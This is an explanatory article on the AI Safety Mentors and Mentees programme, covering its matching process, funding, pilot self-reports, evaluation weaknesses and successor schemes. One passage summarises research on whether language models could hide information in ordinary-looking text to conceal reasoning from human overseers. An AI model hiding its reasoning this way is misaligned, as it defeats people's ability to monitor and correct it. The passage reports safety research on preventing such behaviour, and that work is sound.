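# AI Safety Mentors and Mentees: how a small matching programme worked and what is known of its results

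## What the programme was and how it matched mentors with mentees

AI Safety Mentors and Mentees (M&M) was a small programme that paired people who wanted to work on AI safety with people already working in the field or about to enter it. AI safety is research and other work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, started a pilot in early June 2022 and opened applications to everyone in November. Mentees studied part-time alongside a degree or a job. Their mentors met them regularly, usually for half an hour or an hour, to answer questions and suggest useful reading and contacts. The programme aimed to bring more people into full-time AI safety work, and to do so sooner.

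*AI Safety Mentors and Mentees Program* (Wache, 2023) describes the programme as matchmaking plus some structure for the relationship between mentor and mentee. Hobbhahn announced it on LessWrong, a web forum used by AI safety researchers, on 23 November 2022 (GreaterWrong, 2022). By then the pilot had run for more than five months, with 5 mentors and 10 to 15 mentees.

### Money and administration

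The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-making fund within EA Funds, appears to have funded the pilot. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on sixteen months of grants, lists $50,000 to Hobbhahn, decided in May 2022, for piloting a programme that "approaches and nudges promising people" into AI safety faster. The entry does not name the programme. That it was M&M is inferred from the recipient, the fund, the description and the date, since the pilot began within weeks of the decision. An earlier grant to Hobbhahn, of $30,103 in February 2022, was for AI safety research and seems separate.

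The sum was small for the fund, which in June 2022 gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a research fellowship that places junior AI safety researchers with established mentors.

AI Safety Support, an organisation founded in Australia in 2020 to help people early in an AI safety career or moving into one, handled much of the administration. It had already tried matchmaking in late 2020, when it invited mentors and mentees to sign up for a first round of pairings in which each side could offer or ask for anything it liked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support for its work on the third round of the larger fellowship, SERI MATS.

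### What a newcomer could join in 2022

Several cohort programmes, in which a group starts and finishes together on fixed dates, were already open to newcomers. The AGI Safety Fundamentals course introduced them to the field (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's). *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* described the January to March 2022 round as eight weeks of reading and a final project, with weekly 90-minute discussions in groups of four to six. About 150 people had taken part in the previous round. SERI MATS took much more time. Its winter 2022 round began with six weeks of online training at 10 to 20 hours a week, and selected scholars then spent two months in Berkeley, California, doing research for 40 hours a week. In AI Safety Camp, teams worked on open problems that mentors proposed and supervised. *Applications for AI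 Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* described a virtual camp from January to May, with one hour of work on a normal weekday and seven on a weekend "sprint" day.

Hobbhahn recommended these programmes over his own whenever they suited the applicant. M&M was for the people they missed, and he named gaps in flexibility, guidance and confidence.

Part of the programme's flexibility was in its timing. Hobbhahn argued that most programmes ran once a year, so anyone who had just missed one faced a long wait. The dates around the announcement partly support this. SERI MATS had closed its applications on 24 October, a month before the announcement. *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023* gave 19 January as the deadline for joining a team and 1 March as the date by which the last applicant would have an answer. The argument was weaker for the introductory course, because *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals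 Alignment* offered a round starting in February 2023, at about four hours a week, which a student or employee could fit around other work. Hobbhahn's better argument for mentoring over that course was that people arrive with different interests and doubts. A mentor can build a schedule around them and comment on their projects, while a shared syllabus has to serve the whole group.

The guidance he had in mind was help in finding relevant work and people. A newcomer may spend weeks on a question without learning that an organisation has already worked on it, while someone who knows the field can supply the reference or an introduction in a few minutes. Newcomers may also lack confidence. Writing to a researcher out of the blue or posting on a public forum can be intimidating, and a mentor can make the introduction or simply encourage the mentee to go ahead. Bergal and colleagues give some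 independent support for this worry. They write that when SERI MATS began, junior researchers had very few openings for trying out alignment research, the branch of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Many of those openings were informal mentorships that started with a cold email or a meeting at a conference, which favours people who are bold or already well connected.

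### The five steps

The pilot began in a similarly informal way, with mentors and mentees mostly meeting through personal contacts, for instance at an effective altruism conference or through a local group. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with money and careers, and many of the first funders of AI safety belonged to it.) Hobbhahn called this reliance on contacts unfair. From November 2022 the programme therefore had two public interest forms, one for mentors and one for mentees, and the organisers judged applications case by case. This was the largest change to the matching in the announcement, because people without contacts could now apply.

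On their first call, the mentor and mentee drew up a schedule and agreed what to focus on, how many hours a week the mentee would work, how often they would meet and whether the mentee needed money. They built the plan around the mentee's interest, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), conceptual research or forecasting. For the first few weeks, the mentor usually chose relevant parts of the introductory and advanced AGI Safety Fundamentals reading lists. More specialised reading followed. M&M wrote no curriculum of its own, and for much of the time mentees were studying selected parts of an existing course with a private tutor.

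The learning phase took up most of the programme's default length of 3 to 5 months. Mentees worked mainly on their own, reading posts and books and writing summaries. The programme recommended that each pair meet for 30 or 60 minutes every two weeks, so that the mentor could answer questions, check that the mentee was on track and suggest people to talk to. Mentees' interests tended to shift as they learned more, and the pair then changed or extended the schedule. Pairs could do whatever they both agreed to, and the defaults were for people who did not want to design everything from scratch.

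The organisers encouraged mentees to end with a small project. It could be software, such as code that applies interpretability tools to a neural network, or a post for one of the field's forums. By default, they suggested a distillation, a clear restatement of the mentee's favourite reading from the learning phase. The mentor commented on a draft. Mentees could keep the result private, but Hobbhahn urged them to publish, because a public deadline made them accountable and readers might reply.

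One post from the programme illustrates the second reason. A mentee working with the researcher Jacques Thibodeau wrote about John Wentworth's theory of how minds form concepts, which says that a concept keeps the information about a thing that matters far away from it. The mentee argued that an AI with such concepts would care about how things look from outside and ignore their inner structure. If told to make diamonds, it might make something cheaper that was equally hard and shiny. Wentworth replied, praising the post for separating his specific theory from the general idea behind it. He then explained that the argument was wrong because inner structure can also matter at a distance. A tree's DNA is hidden inside it, for example, but trees far apart share the same sequence. A newcomer without a mentor would find it hard to arrange this kind of exchange with the person best placed to correct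 them.

The programme ended with a call in which mentor and mentee discussed whether the mentee had enjoyed the work and what the mentee's strengths were. If the mentee wanted to continue, they planned what to apply for next, whether a job, a doctoral programme or a grant. The mentor could also write a reference, and after several months of one-to-one meetings would know the candidate better than the staff of most other programmes could. Hobbhahn had the ambitious goal that more than 80% of mentees would by this stage be able to win funding from a large effective altruism funder for full-time study or research. He also expected those who finished to meet most or all of the admission criteria for the SERI MATS fellowship, which looked for an understanding of the field equal to having completed the introductory course, some experience of technical research and strong motivation. A few months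 of guided reading could plausibly provide that understanding, but research experience is harder to gain in that time, so the target depended heavily on admitting people who already had it.

### Who could take part

Mentees had to intend to work full-time in AI safety within about two years. There were no formal requirements, but the organisers strongly preferred people who could take a job or win independent funding soon after finishing. Most mentees in the pilot were master's or doctoral students in computer science, machine learning or physics. Hobbhahn advised students in the middle of a bachelor's degree to focus on the degree and apply later. He expected to send many other applicants to the introductory course unless they had a specific reason to need individual mentoring. After the pilot, the organisers thought mentees needed to commit consistently to at least five hours a week for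 the mentoring to be worth either person's time.

Mentors needed only a decent overview of the field, enough to direct someone to the right articles, organisations and researchers, and 30 minutes a week for each mentee. Hobbhahn thought the ideal mentors were people early in their careers, such as doctoral students, engineers in industry and independent researchers. He especially sought mentors from under-represented groups, including women and people from developing countries. In 2020, AI Safety Support had similarly accepted anyone in at least the third year of a doctorate as a mentor, because it considered the field too young to have many veterans. The 17 mentors in the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS, by contrast, included some of the best-known alignment researchers. M&M mentors did not have to supervise original research, so the programme could draw on a much larger pool of people.

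The organisers kept paperwork light, aiming for less than 10 minutes per person over the whole programme. Mentees gave bank details if payment was involved and filled in a survey at the end, and mentors added a row to a spreadsheet for each new mentee. Hobbhahn and AI Safety Support handled the remaining paperwork.

### How far it was a volunteer programme

Most mentees were paid during the pilot. The default was $30 an hour, which Hobbhahn put at roughly twice what a teaching assistant earned in Germany, and the exact amount depended on need. Without the money, some mentees would have had to work a second job and could not have taken part. Mentors could be paid too, but most had a stable income and worked unpaid.

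The cost per mentee was small. Five hours a week at the default rate comes to about $2,000 over three months and $3,300 over five. A $50,000 budget spent entirely on mentees would therefore cover 15 to 25 of them. By comparison, a SERI MATS scholar who completed both stages of the winter 2022 round could receive $22,000 in stipends.

When the organisers opened applications to everyone, they made unpaid participation the default for both mentors and mentees, because they suspected that the offer of pay had led some mentees to promise more time than they had. Money remained available to anyone who needed it, and Hobbhahn said the bar for need would be low. He also accepted that pay can give a person structure and a sense of obligation, and would count this as a reason to fund someone, though not the main one. A master's student in theoretical computer science with precarious finances had applied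 offering three to six hours a week, unaware that support existed, and wrote under the announcement that with support the figure could probably double. Without it, the student would have been working close to the minimum at which the organisers thought mentoring worthwhile.

### The mentor's time

The programme's defaults allow an estimate of how much time a mentor spent on each mentee. Meeting every two weeks comes to six or seven meetings over three months, or about eleven over five months. Total meeting time therefore ranges from a little over 3 hours, for three months of 30-minute meetings, to about 11 hours, for five months of hour-long ones. This excludes messages, preparation and comments on the final project. Hobbhahn used 5 to 15 hours of a mentor's time per mentee in an example of when the programme would be worthwhile, which suggests that he allowed a few hours for this other work.

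A mentee studying five hours a week puts in ten hours between fortnightly meetings, so there were 10 to 20 hours of study for each hour of a mentor's time. A group course takes less of a leader's time per participant. A discussion leader in the AGI Safety Fundamentals course spent about ten and a half hours in seven weekly meetings with four to six people, or roughly two hours per participant. That difference supports Hobbhahn's advice to prefer cohort programmes whenever possible and to keep individual mentoring for people whose needs a group could not meet.

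Hobbhahn expected mentors to remain the bottleneck however the programme developed. Many people would benefit from individual mentoring, but each would take time from somebody who could be doing AI safety work. Each mentee needed half an hour or an hour every two weeks, and answering messages between meetings would take more of a mentor's time and attention. Mentors got little in return beyond a network and teaching experience. Hobbhahn thought most would take part for altruistic reasons, and it is hard to increase that kind of motivation on demand. Payment would not easily have helped, since most mentors had already declined it.

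For these reasons he did not expect M&M to grow very large. He was also unsure how much it should grow, because he did not yet know whether it was worth the mentors' time. He was cautiously optimistic, since mentoring had been more useful and less time-consuming than he had expected. Mentors were soon in short supply. When the computer science student asked how to amend the application, the student was told to send in a new one and warned that the programme's new mentors were busy and a match might not come soon. A later volunteer scheme had the same shortage, and *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia* reports that mentees usually outnumber mentors.

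## What the pilot found, and how much it shows

According to Hobbhahn's post announcing AI Safety Mentors and Mentees, the pilot had 5 mentors and 10 to 15 mentees after a little over five months, though some mentees had paused or stopped early. He did not give an exact count of pairs, but if each mentee had one mentor, there were at most about 10 to 15, or two to three mentees per mentor. Most mentees had not started in June, so only three had finished or nearly finished by November, and he reported estimates of the programme's effect from only those three.

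### The measures of success

The organisers wanted more full-time AI safety researchers and engineers, and they judged M&M mainly by whether it made mentees more likely to have a full-time career in AI safety and whether it helped them get there sooner. Both measures require comparing what happened to a mentee with what would have happened without the programme. Hobbhahn acknowledged that this is hard to evaluate. He relied mostly on the mentees' own estimates and the mentors' impressions, and asked readers to suggest a more accurate method.

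He also said that if a mentor spent 5 to 15 hours on a mentee, raising the mentee's chance of full-time work in the field by 10 percentage points, or bringing that work forward by 3 months, would already be a good outcome. With a 10-point increase, mentoring ten people would add one person to the field on average and take 50 to 150 hours, or about one to four weeks of full-time work for one mentor. Starting 3 months earlier would add about 500 hours of full-time work per mentee, for 5 to 15 hours of mentoring.

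### What the mentees and mentors reported

The three mentees had each spent between 50 and 100 hours on the programme. They estimated that M&M had raised their probability of getting deeper into AI safety by 15, 20 and 30 percentage points, a mean of about 22. They also estimated that it had saved them 0, 3 and 10 months, a mean of a little over 4. All three gains in probability were above the organisers' bar, and two of the three time savings reached it.

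Hobbhahn did not report what chance the mentees thought they had of working in AI safety before they joined. A mentee who went from 10% to 40% would have been turned towards the field by the programme, while one who went from 65% to 95% would probably have entered it anyway. M&M asked for people who already intended to work full-time in AI safety within about two years, so a high starting point is more likely.

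The mentees liked the structure, the accountability and the freedom to choose topics. They disliked missing the weekly goals they had set. All three would recommend the programme to a friend in a similar position.

Three of the five mentors thought the programme had been worth their time. The other two were unsure, but thought it would be worthwhile under slightly different conditions. All five wanted to continue, though two would do so only with such changes, which Hobbhahn did not describe. Some mentors were surprised by how much a half-hour conversation every two weeks could help.

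The mentors knew what else they could have done with their time, and most were unpaid, so their wish to continue is some evidence that the programme was worth that time. But they could not see what a mentee would have done alone, so they were less able to judge how much they had helped. Hobbhahn also did not report how many hours they spent. Pairs met for 30 to 60 minutes every one to four weeks, so over the default three to five months they could have met for anywhere from about 2 to about 22 hours in total. Since the bar was based on 5 to 15 mentor-hours per mentee, the results cannot be fully checked against it.

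### Five hours a week, and the effect of pay

All five mentors agreed that mentoring made sense only if the mentee could consistently commit at least 5 hours a week. A likely reason is that a meeting takes the mentor just as long when the mentee has read little since the last one. SPAR, a part-time volunteer research programme, has a similar minimum, typically asking mentees for 5 to 20 hours a week over three months.

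The threshold of 5 hours a week was a shared judgement, and Hobbhahn published no comparison of mentees above and below it. The three mentees' own hours fit it loosely. Over three to five months, 50 hours averages about 2 to 4 hours a week, and 100 hours about 5 to 8. So at least one of the pilot's apparent successes averaged less than the minimum, unless the person with the fewest hours finished quickly. The rule may still be sound, because the mentors cared about consistency and an average doesn't show how steadily someone worked. But these figures suggest that 5 hours was more a sensible rule of thumb than a point below which mentoring stopped working.

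Some of the pilot's mentees had promised more time than they could give. Hobbhahn attributed this to the planning fallacy rather than to bad intentions. *Backward planning*, a psychology paper on how people predict completion times, describes this fallacy as an optimistic bias in which people underestimate how long a task will take even though they realise that similar tasks took longer before. For example, a student whose thesis chapter takes four weeks instead of the expected two will have less time for AI safety than they promised.

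Pay could make this worse, because an hourly rate gave mentees a reason to name a high number of weekly hours in the first call. The organisers stopped paying by default for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, but students also misjudge their free time when they aren't paid, and the pilot had too few unpaid mentees to test the effect of pay properly.

Removing pay also carried a risk. All three mentees who finished or nearly finished had received funding, which may have helped to keep them going, and all three valued the accountability. The pilot's results come from a paid programme, but most people who joined after November 2022 would be unpaid. Hobbhahn set a low bar for financial support, which reduced this difference but did not remove it.

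### Counting the other mentees

The mean gain of 22 points covers only the three mentees who got furthest. Their gains add up to 65 points, and their savings to 13 months. If we assume that the other 7 to 12 mentees gained nothing, the averages across everyone who took part are much smaller.

| Mentees counted | Mean gain in probability | Mean time saved |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 who had finished or nearly finished | about 22 points | 4.3 months |
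| 10, with no effect on the other 7 | 6.5 points | 1.3 months |
| 15, with no effect on the other 12 | 4.3 points | 0.9 months |

On these assumptions the programme misses both parts of the bar. The assumptions are pessimistic, because many of the other mentees had started late and were still working through their reading. To bring the average up to 10 points, the rest would have needed to gain about 5 points each if there were 10 mentees in total, or about 7 each if there were 15. That is a third to a half of the lowest gain that any of the three reported, so the pilot could have met the bar even if most mentees got much less out of it than the three did.

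Holton and Yagudin, of the research consultancy Arb Research, faced the same problem when they assessed AI Safety Camp at its organisers' request. Of the 24 former participants who answered their survey, 4 (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another 8 said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. But the camp had 249 participants, and if it was pivotal for none of those who did not reply, the rate would be only 1.6%.

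To narrow the range, they looked up the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps. They found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, excluding work that came out of the camp itself. Of these, 8 had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields, so 7.9% of the 101 had plausibly changed direction. Their final estimate was 5 to 10%. The rate suggested by the survey was roughly twice the rate supported by the career records. If the three M&M mentees overstated their gains to the same degree, their true mean gain would be about 10 points, which is the organisers' threshold. The two programmes asked different questions, so this is only a rough guide to how much self-reports might need to be discounted.

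### What each result cost

At the default rate of $30 an hour, 50 to 100 hours of study cost $1,500 to $3,000 per mentee. If the mean gain of 22 points were real and meant a full-time career, M&M would have paid mentees about $7,000 to $14,000 for each additional person in the field. Holton and Yagudin put the cost of a new researcher through AI Safety Camp at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, so M&M looks cheap by comparison. But the M&M figure leaves out administration and the mentors' time, and it rests on reports from its three most advanced mentees.

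A less favourable calculation divides the whole $50,000 grant by the 0.65 of an additional person implied by those three estimates, which gives about $77,000 per additional person. This is almost certainly too high, because it assumes the pilot had used up the grant, when the organisers still had money to offer new participants, and it again leaves out anyone else's progress. Holton and Yagudin calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund's grants for people learning AI safety research skills averaged $53,000 for a year, so even $77,000 is about the cost of a year and a half of such a grant.

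By the same calculation, if each mentee took 5 to 15 mentor-hours and gained only 4.3 to 6.5 points, bringing in one additional person would take about 80 to 350 mentor-hours, or two to nine weeks of full-time work. That is well short of the organisers' target, but still a small amount of time to spend on somebody who might work in the field for years. Hobbhahn's argument that small effects could justify the programme therefore still holds in the pessimistic case, provided that the remaining effect is real and the people the programme brings in do useful work.

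### Whether the mentees could know

The mentees' estimates are the weakest part of the evidence. People who have just finished a programme can say whether they enjoyed it and how much they learned, but it is much harder for them to say what they would have done without it.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, tested how well participants judge a programme's effect on them, using data from three American employment programmes. Each had been studied in a large experiment, so the economists could compare participants' opinions with good estimates of its effect on people like them. They found essentially no relationship in the Job Training Partnership Act study or the National Supported Work demonstration. In Connecticut's Jobs First programme, they found a modest positive relationship, mainly among older participants, and suspected that a better-worded survey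 question was the reason.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox found in *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, a separate paper on the Job Training Partnership Act data, that participants' ratings did follow some easily observed things. People rated the programme more highly if they had received more intensive services, were doing well afterwards, or had seen their situation improve since they joined. All of these can happen without the programme causing any improvement. An M&M mentee who had studied for 100 hours would certainly have noticed a change, but much of the reading was public, and a motivated doctoral student might have done it anyway.

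These findings are still a good reason not to treat a reported change of 20 points as a measured one, even though they come from job training, which is very different from AI safety. Graduate students with technical backgrounds may be better at reasoning about probabilities, and M&M asked directly about the change the programme had made, which is better than inferring an effect from satisfaction.

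M&M's question was also loosely worded. The organisers' measure was a full-time career in AI safety, but the estimates they reported were about "getting deeper into AI safety", with independent research and full-time work as examples. A mentee who won a six-month grant and then returned to ordinary software engineering could fairly claim to have got deeper into the field. The gain in full-time careers could therefore be smaller than 22 points even if all three estimates were accurate.

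The three mentees also had reasons to be generous. They had received money from the programme, many participants had joined through personal contacts, and a mentor might later write them a reference. This could raise the numbers even if everyone answered honestly. The three also didn't include anyone who had stopped early, who might have been less enthusiastic. MATS, as SERI MATS is now called, faced a similar bias in a 2025 survey of its alumni. It noted that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to respond, and advised treating the answers as an upper bound on the fellowship's effect.

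### A comparison group

Without a comparison group, the pilot could not correct for any of this. That was, and still is, normal for the field. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited 17 programmes and found that none had published results for any comparison group. Those that discussed counterfactual effects relied on participants' own reports. Only two published caveats alongside their main figure, so Hobbhahn, whose post reported small numbers and stated his doubts openly, was more candid than most larger programmes have been since.

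Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people whom a programme narrowly accepted with people whom it narrowly rejected, and checking public records to see who was working in AI safety 18 months later. The pilot could not easily have done this, because it had found most of its mentees through contacts and had no pool of scored applicants. The public forms that opened in November 2022 made a similar comparison possible. Mentors were in short supply, so the organisers could have tracked suitable applicants who never got a match.

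The small number of participants would still have been a problem. If half of the applicants would have entered the field anyway, reliably detecting a rise to 60% would take nearly 400 people in each group. M&M had at most 15 mentees, and its organisers never planned to make it very large. Thomas-Walters saw the same problem in programmes several times larger and recommended pooling their data.

No survey of mentees could show whether the programme also made the field larger. If a mentee takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field has not grown, even though the mentee's career has changed. Thomas-Walters found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything on this. For M&M, this problem matters most where mentees went on to compete for a fixed number of jobs or fellowship places, and less where they began independent research that nobody else would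 have done.

After the pilot, Hobbhahn called the basic idea of matching mentors with mentees "probably useful" but was unsure whether M&M's version was the best one. The organisers still opened applications, and said they would evaluate the programme regularly to avoid wasting people's time.

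## What followed the pilot, and what was never reported

Very little is public about what happened to M&M after applications opened in November 2022. The evidence is a few comments under the announcement, a LessWrong page that Magdalena Wache created in May 2023, and seven research posts attached to that page.

### After applications opened

Some of the first interest came from people outside the group of graduate students who had filled the pilot. An independent researcher working on alignment full-time, alone and with no structure, asked for something even less formal than M&M, anywhere from an hour a week in person to a 15-minute video call every few weeks. The researcher was told that M&M could already arrange this. Someone else asked whether AI policy counted. The computer science student was told of "a couple of new mentors", so the pilot's five mentors had become perhaps seven, and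 the new ones already had little time to spare.

Hobbhahn's post also invited readers to help design and run the programme, or to take over parts of it, but there is no public sign that anyone did.

Neither Hobbhahn nor Wache appears to have published a closing report, and the programme has no public end date. The announcement was also posted on the EA Forum, where a reader later asked what had been learned from M&M and why it had stopped. That is the only comment on the post, and nobody has replied. The programme has probably ended, as the reader assumed, but this is unconfirmed.

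A closing report could have included answers from the final survey, which at least some of the mentees who had not finished by November probably answered. It could also have shown whether ending default pay led people to promise only the hours they could give, how many strangers applied through the public forms, and how many of them found a mentor. Hobbhahn's target for the share of mentees able to win funding would be fairly easy to check against public grant records, but only with a list of the mentees, and the closest thing to one is Wache's page.

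### Magdalena Wache's page

LessWrong users can group posts under a tag, which has its own page and description. Wache created the tag for M&M on 10 May 2023, wrote its short description, and added the announcement and six research posts. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had co-written two of the six, added a seventh research post.

Nothing more is documented about Wache's part, and there is no known record of her organising the programme or being a mentor or mentee in it. She made the page about six months after Hobbhahn asked for help with operations, so she may have been responding to him, but anyone familiar with M&M could have written the description in a few minutes. Only one of the six posts mentions M&M, so either somebody had told her which authors took part or she guessed from the acknowledgements.

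### The seven posts

If these posts came from M&M, they are its most concrete known results. Several of the seven are much more ambitious than the distillation the programme suggested by default.

Fabien Roger wrote three of them. The most widely approved, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which is meant to find out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. CCS trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model. Nobody tells the probe which answers are right. It sees each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and gives each version a probability of being true, p₀ and p₁. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

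L = min(p₀, p₁)² + (p₀ + p₁ − 1)²

The first term penalises a probe that does not clearly favour either answer, and the second penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. A useless probe that gives 0.4 to everything scores 0.2.

Roger found that trained probes sometimes scored worse than 0.2 on new questions, although they still classified most of them correctly. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the method allows the experimenter to reverse all the answers when accuracy falls below 50%. He then ran CCS repeatedly, each time excluding the directions it had already found. In one of the two models, removing the first direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, and after 20 rounds the average had fallen only slightly. CCS was therefore finding one of many directions that separate true statements from false ones, and nothing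 showed that this direction represented the model's "beliefs".

One of the method's inventors replied at length and agreed with most of this, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts errors by a factor of five. Other researchers later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition CCS relies on. A forum discussion of their result in December 2023 linked to Roger's post, so other people in the field were evidently using his work.

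His second post, *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, relies on a limit of language models, which can carry out only about as many steps in sequence as they have layers before they must produce a word. Roger guessed that the first AGIs would have fewer than 2,000 layers, too few to work out a plan for defeating humanity before producing a word, so they would have to do their long reasoning in written English, where people could inspect it. He gave this picture a probability of about 20% if AGI arrives before 2030. He thought its main weakness was that training might teach a model to hide information in ordinary-looking text, and he recommended research on preventing this. In 2023 he and Greenblatt wrote a paper on the problem, *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, which the writer Gwern includes in a list of papers titled *‘AI safety’ tag*.

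The third, *How Do Induction Heads Actually Work in Transformers With Finite Capacity*, is a smaller piece of interpretability research. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. Roger argued that the usual explanation is incomplete because the model's internal channels are too narrow to copy any possible word without heavy compression. He proposed two detailed mechanisms and tested them on a small two-layer model. Neither fitted well, and he asked readers for better ideas.

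Samuel Nellessen's two posts with Kirchner are closer to the guided learning that M&M described. The first, signed Sam and Jan, asks how an AI could learn what people mean by a concept such as "tree", when even people struggle to define one. People still understand each other, so the authors looked for an explanation in the way brains learn. The second, *Mathematical Foundations*, starts from the old idea that neurons which fire together wire together. In their version, each connection weight wᵢ grows when its input xᵢ and the neuron's output y are active together, and otherwise decays at a rate ρ:

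τ Δwᵢ = xᵢy − ρwᵢ

Once the weights stop changing on average, they must satisfy ρw = Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This makes w an eigenvector of C and, under reasonable assumptions, the one with the largest eigenvalue. In that case, the neuron has learned the single summary of its inputs that keeps the most variation. The authors said this was standard introductory material in computational neuroscience. The new part was to be a link to John Wentworth's theory of concepts, and they planned to develop that link in later posts.

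Wuschel Schulz wrote about the same theory in the post about AI and diamonds that Wentworth corrected. The remaining author, Michael Oesterle, argued in *The Inter-Agent Facet of AI Alignment* that an AI could want what its designers intended, act competently and still cause harm because of what other agents were doing. His main example was the tragedy of the commons, in which the users of a shared resource each act sensibly but together ruin it. He wanted this treated as a separate part of the alignment problem and suggested borrowing remedies from game theory, such as changing agents' rewards or restricting what they can do. In a footnote he recorded a good objection from Erik Jenner, who had commented on the draft. Jenner argued that an AI that failed badly among other agents without first asking humans for help would either be misaligned in the ordinary sense or have a very odd gap in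 its abilities.

### Whether the programme produced them

The acknowledgements are the best evidence of who helped whom.

| Author | Posts | Help the author acknowledged | Mentions M&M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulz | 1 | Jacques Thibodeau, named as mentor | Yes |
| Roger | 3 | Hobbhahn in all three, with other readers in two | No |
| Nellessen, with Kirchner | 2 | Ideas and guidance from Kirchner, in the first post | No |
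| Oesterle | 1 | Kirchner, Jenner and Logan Smith | No |

Hobbhahn ran the programme and is named in all three of Roger's posts, so he may have been Roger's mentor. Kirchner guided Nellessen, commented on Oesterle's draft and added the M&M tag to Oesterle's post himself, which suggests that he was a mentor too. But researchers also read each other's drafts as a favour, and only Schulz's post establishes who the mentor was.

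The tag is not enough to show that the other posts came from the programme, because LessWrong users can attach it to unrelated posts. They later did so with a project proposal for AI Safety Camp, one writer's account of setting up a fellowship, and a call for applications to the Global AI Safety Fellowship 2025. Wache's and Kirchner's use of the tag deserves more trust because it came early and fits the acknowledgements.

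Even if all four main authors were mentees, M&M might have made little difference to some of them. Roger was running experiments on a model with 11 billion parameters, and somebody who can do that would probably have published something without a conversation every two weeks. Hobbhahn may have improved the drafts or suggested a question, but that is a smaller effect than bringing a new researcher into the field. Nellessen's case looks stronger. He called the work his first research project and credited Kirchner with some of the original ideas, so without Kirchner it might not have existed in that form. But Kirchner was also a co-author, and so gave much more than the 30 minutes a week that M&M asked of its mentors.

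The page probably also shows the programme at its best, because a mentee who lost interest after three months of reading, or who kept a final project private, would have left nothing to tag. Four authors would be 27% to 40% of the pilot's 10 to 15 mentees, and a smaller share of everyone who took part once applications had opened. That is a respectable publication rate for a part-time programme, but it does not show how many people found full-time work.

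Hobbhahn had listed the reaction of the wider AI safety community as one sign of success, and readers' votes are a rough measure of it. By April 2026, two of Roger's posts had 166 and 142 points on Wache's page, against 62 for the announcement itself. The other five posts had between 12 and 34. Most of the points therefore went to Roger, who probably needed the programme least.

### What a short survey could have recorded

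Wache did write a retrospective of a different project, the 2023 AI Safety Europe Retreat, which had 67 participants. Four months after the retreat, 36 of them answered a survey, which counted the collaborations and applications they reported.

M&M could have asked almost the same questions. Mentees could have listed the jobs, grants and fellowships they had applied for since their final call and said which they got. Others could check many of these answers, unlike a mentee's guess that mentoring had raised their chances by 20 percentage points. M&M could also have asked whether mentor and mentee were still in touch or had begun working together.

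M&M pairs finished at different times, so the organisers would have had to send each mentee the survey four months after that mentee's last call, which would have been little trouble with so few people. At the retreat's response rate, 10 to 15 mentees would have sent back only five to eight replies, but that would still have been about twice the pilot's three. The organisers also knew the mentees well enough to follow up with those who didn't reply.

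Such a survey would have had no comparison group either, but it could have detected a failure quite reliably. If hardly anyone had applied for anything four months later, M&M would have failed at its main purpose, whatever the mentees felt about it.

### Who tried the model again

Eighteen months after M&M opened to everyone, AI Safety Quest and Sci.STEPS, two groups that help people find their way into research careers, started a very similar programme. Rogero and the forum user Valentin2026 (2024) announced the joint pilot in *Mentorship in AGI Safety (MAGIS)*. They argued that technical bootcamps and research programmes had multiplied over the previous year while mentoring had not kept up, leaving a "staggering gap". Hobbhahn had described much the same gap in 2022. If M&M was still running in May 2024, it was evidently too small to fill that gap.

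MAGIS also matched individual pairs, using what people wrote about their background and goals. *MAGIS 2024* set the length at three months, the short end of M&M's default, with the option to continue. The bigger difference was that MAGIS offered help with careers, soft skills and technical experience instead of M&M's reading plan and final project. A mentor can give career advice in a few conversations, without assigned reading, so MAGIS may depend less on finding mentees with five free hours a week.

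MAGIS first ran in seasons. Sci.STEPS later took AI safety mentors into its general mentoring scheme for young scientists, and *Call for mentors from AI Safety and academia* said they would be matched with AI safety mentees "just like in a MAGIS season". The requirements for mentors were even lower than M&M's, as it was enough to know how to apply for a doctorate, choose a research direction or look for a job in AI safety. Pairs no longer needed a fixed starting date, which moved MAGIS towards the flexibility Hobbhahn wanted in 2022. The calls for participants are good evidence that people still want this kind of help, but they cannot show whether it gets anyone into the field.

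Mentoring built around a research project has reached many more people. MATS's *Kay Kozaronek*, a profile of a former participant, gives 58 scholars and 17 mentors for the winter 2022–23 cohort, which was under way when M&M opened its forms. That is about 3.4 scholars per mentor, only slightly more than the two or three in M&M's pilot, so MATS reached more people mainly because it had more mentors. It also reduced their workload. In that cohort it introduced a staff team to coach scholars and help them when they got stuck. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes how MATS makes it easier for mentors to take on a junior researcher by providing funding, housing and training. The retrospective also reports that mentors' own mentoring abilities improved by 18% on average.

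When a mentee works on the mentor's own research question, the mentor also gets help with research they wanted done. This probably makes it easier to recruit busy mentors, and SPAR's part-time projects show that it doesn't require a full-time fellowship. But the mentee has to be ready to do research. Someone still deciding which problems matter, or whether to enter the field at all, may first need the kind of reading and conversation that M&M offered.
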